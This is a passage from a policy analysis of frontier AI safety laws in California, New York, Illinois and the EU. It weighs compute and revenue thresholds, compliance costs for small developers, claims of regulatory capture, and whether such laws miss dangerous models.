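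If thresholds held developers back, models would cluster just below them. Public estimates of training compute are too inexact to reveal such a cluster, so the deterrent effect can only be judged from developers' incentives. The American laws seem to give developers little incentive to stay below the thresholds.

### Costs for firms outside the law

Companies that only use or build on other developers' models probably have no duties under the state laws, but their customers, suppliers and investors may still make demands of them because of those laws. National Law Review advises businesses to require AI vendors to certify that they comply, provide transparency reports and audit summaries, and report safety incidents by fixed deadlines. In *United States*, Tam recommends reviewing contracts with AI developers and strengthening internal testing.

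Brookings expects safety reports and risk assessments to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, so startups may adopt them voluntarily. Some venture investors worry that this will raise costs for the companies they fund, while others see good governance as a sign that a startup is ready to grow.

These demands could help or hurt a small firm. A purchasing department might send a twenty-person vendor the same contract it wrote for OpenAI. But a vendor that builds on OpenAI's model can pass on OpenAI's published safety framework, which the vendor could hardly have obtained by negotiation. The evidence here is mostly advice from lawyers, who sell help with compliance, and it doesn't establish what buyers require. Critics of the laws acknowledge a wider shortage of data. In *The Evidence Gap*, another a16z article, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write that judges almost never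 have the data to weigh the costs of state laws against their benefits.

Firms the law doesn't cover could also lose access to open models. Appenzeller says that open-source work in the United States has slowed partly because companies fear lawsuits over the models they release, and that in some areas the best open models now come from China. The strength of Chinese open models is well documented, but the cause is harder to establish, since an American company may keep its parameters secret simply to protect its revenue. The objection was stronger against SB 1047 than it is against SB 53, which adds little legal risk because it has no shutdown duty and doesn't make a developer liable for harm that other people do with its model.

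### The smallest covered developer

A duty that costs every company about the same takes a larger share of a small company's budget. The EU's systemic-risk tier is the best place to test this because it has no revenue threshold. The French startup Mistral is a good example, since Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the tier's compute threshold.

The Future Society called compliance costs negligible, but by its own figures they take a larger share of the investment in smaller models. The share is 0.07% for a model at 10^26 FLOP, 0.42% at 10^25 and 1.34% at 10^24. This is because documentation and quality management cost €360,000 regardless of the model's size, and internal testing time grows by only a third with each tenfold increase in compute.

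For GPT-4, which it takes to be about the size of Mistral Large 2, it estimates compliance at roughly €1 million, or 0.22% of a €457 million investment that includes buying all the chips and paying half of OpenAI's staff for a year. A startup that rents its chips spends far less. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed for mid-2024, a run of this size cost about $15 million, and €1 million is 7 or 8% of that. It is about a third of the cost of a run just above 10^25 FLOP at mid-2026 prices. These shares would be lower if staff and research were counted. Still, cheaper chips reduce the cost of a run but not of lawyers and evaluators, so the relative burden on the smallest covered developers increases over time.

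The estimate also leaves out the cost of better security and of changes to the model itself, and it assumes that each company already has people who try to make its models misbehave, as the leading developers did in 2023. Working out what the law requires is a further fixed cost. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but that it is unclear what this means in practice. The EU's Code of Practice is meant to fill in the detail.

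Supporters of the RAISE Act have used the Code as evidence that such duties are bearable. Gounardes (2025) and his fellow sponsor Alex Bores pointed out in their joint statement, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had chosen to follow it. Mistral signed as well. But the EU act binds providers whether they sign or not, and CSET explains that signatories are presumed to comply with the act. A signature therefore shows that a company finds following the Code easier than proving compliance some other way, but following it may still be expensive.

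The American revenue threshold removes most of this problem. If the duties cost $1.5 million, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.3% of it on them, and a company with $100 billion spends 0.0015%. The smaller company's share is 200 times larger, but 0.3% of revenue is unlikely to decide whether it can compete.

a16z nevertheless considers $500 million too low. It cites a company that reached that yearly rate of revenue after about 15 months with few employees, and objects to placing it in the same category as Google and Meta. Appenzeller and Perault had earlier recommended revenue thresholds because a company with enough sales can afford lawyers, and had written favourably of a Texas proposal to set one at $100 billion. Among the five developers most likely to owe SB 53's heavier duties, only Google and Meta earned that much in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic would have been exempt.

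### What a company's endorsement shows

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which it called "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Mondaq. Critics find such support suspicious. In *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Perault discusses how regulatory capture could entrench the technology giants.

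Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a sharply critical newsletter article, illustrates the mechanism with an example from 1906. The large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection, persuaded Congress to have taxpayers fund it, and saw the same requirements extended to their smaller competitors. The article interprets OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory national safety rules in the same way. The comparison fails for small competitors because Illinois's audits and safety frameworks apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that wanted to burden startups would have lobbied for a lower threshold, but Anthropic proposed exempting them.

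Supporters take endorsement as a sign that the duties are light. According to Brookings, Anthropic said SB 53 largely matched what it already did. Bores told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the RAISE bill mostly replicated large companies' voluntary commitments. He argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that careful companies have another reason to want a law, because a common minimum relieves the pressure to skip safety steps when competitors skip them.

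A law can place a low burden on a company and still serve its interests. A company that already pays for safety work loses little when the law requires it, and gains if its rivals now have to pay too. Under the state laws, however, the rivals that have to pay most are other large developers with weaker practices.

The companies' record on SB 1047 helps distinguish between the explanations. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed that stricter bill, and Anthropic had reservations until legislators amended it. A year later, OpenAI and Meta acknowledged good points in SB 53 without endorsing it, as Wharton reports, and Google didn't oppose it either. Large companies resisted a bill that required yearly audits and safeguards before training but accepted one that mostly required disclosure, which suggests that SB 53 places little burden on them. Their resistance to SB 1047 also counts against the idea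 that they support any rule that would hurt startups, because its cost threshold could have covered well-funded ones.

OpenAI's support for the Illinois law is harder to explain by low burden alone, since that law also requires yearly audits. The company may now be large enough not to mind the audits, or may prefer similar state laws to conflicting ones. Mondaq reports that OpenAI described the three state laws as the beginnings of a national framework.

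Opponents have interests as well. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz signed contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other bills. Tech Brew (2025) lists a $100 million political fund, financed by venture capital firms and AI companies, among Bores's adversaries. An endorsement or a campaign shows what a company expects for itself but doesn't measure what a law would cost a challenger.

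### Whether narrow laws widen

A law that covers few developers today may make it easier to pass one that covers many. SB 53's findings about smaller companies give this fear some support, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that the law recommends that later legislation consider more than computing power. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) adds that when states settle on a few competing frameworks, the strictest usually becomes the national standard. Even a favourable assessment, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

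From 2024 to early 2026, though, the laws became milder. SB 53 dropped the pre-training safeguards and audits in SB 1047, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes SB 53's weakening to industry lobbying. New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The legislature passed a version with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amended act cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

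Only some of the changes made New York's law lighter. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the law goes beyond California's on incident response, disclosure of ownership, penalties and oversight. New York's regulators can also make rules, which could add duties without a new law.

Since mid-2026, legislators have again been adding duties, such as Illinois's yearly audits, mostly without changing the thresholds. According to National Law Review, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require audits, risk frameworks and incident reports, with obligations that depend on a developer's size. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes an earlier draft by the same sponsors that would override certain state laws on AI development for three years.

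The record therefore offers little support for the prediction that legislators will lower the thresholds, and more for the prediction that they will add requirements for companies above them. So far, the heaviest new requirements have applied only to large developers. A startup that passes 10^26 can't assume this will continue, because Newsom's November proposals on incident reporting and whistleblowers would apply to it too. A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers each year, even if legislators don't change it.

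### The opposite criticism

Other critics think these laws cover too few developers. Transformer cites Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab, which reportedly does large training runs but has no revenue. New York's original cost threshold would have applied to such a company. SB 53 imposes at most its lighter duties on it, however powerful its model is.

Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom convened, warns that training compute predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how a model is distributed and used. The report still considers compute perhaps the best measure based on a developer's inputs, since alternatives such as cost or data set size are hard to compare between companies.

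Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to narrow laws on different grounds. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but consider them far from complete, because the industry's concentration grew out of older markets that Congress never regulated, including cloud computing, search and app stores. If they are right, exempting startups from safety rules does little to help those startups compete with Google.

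The Center for Data Innovation worries about burdening harmless models and about missing dangerous ones, but legislators can't correct both errors by moving one threshold. Suppose Fir, a startup with $60 million in revenue, trains a harmless general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Hazel, with $10 million in revenue, uses 10^24 operations to distil a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. Any compute threshold low enough to cover Hazel also covers Fir. The same is true of any revenue threshold, because Hazel has less revenue too.

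Covering fewer developers weakens the charge that a law entrenches incumbents but strengthens the charge that it misses dangerous models. Capability tests or a power to add individual models would ease this conflict. Legislators can also make the duties lighter for smaller developers, so that covering one by mistake burdens it less.

New York's amendments show how hard it is to ease the burden on startups without losing coverage elsewhere. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) observed that the original bill's clause on distilled models widened the bill's coverage, while its cost threshold narrowed it. The final act dropped both provisions. This lightens the duties of startups with expensive models and little revenue, but it also removes the only test aimed at distilled models.
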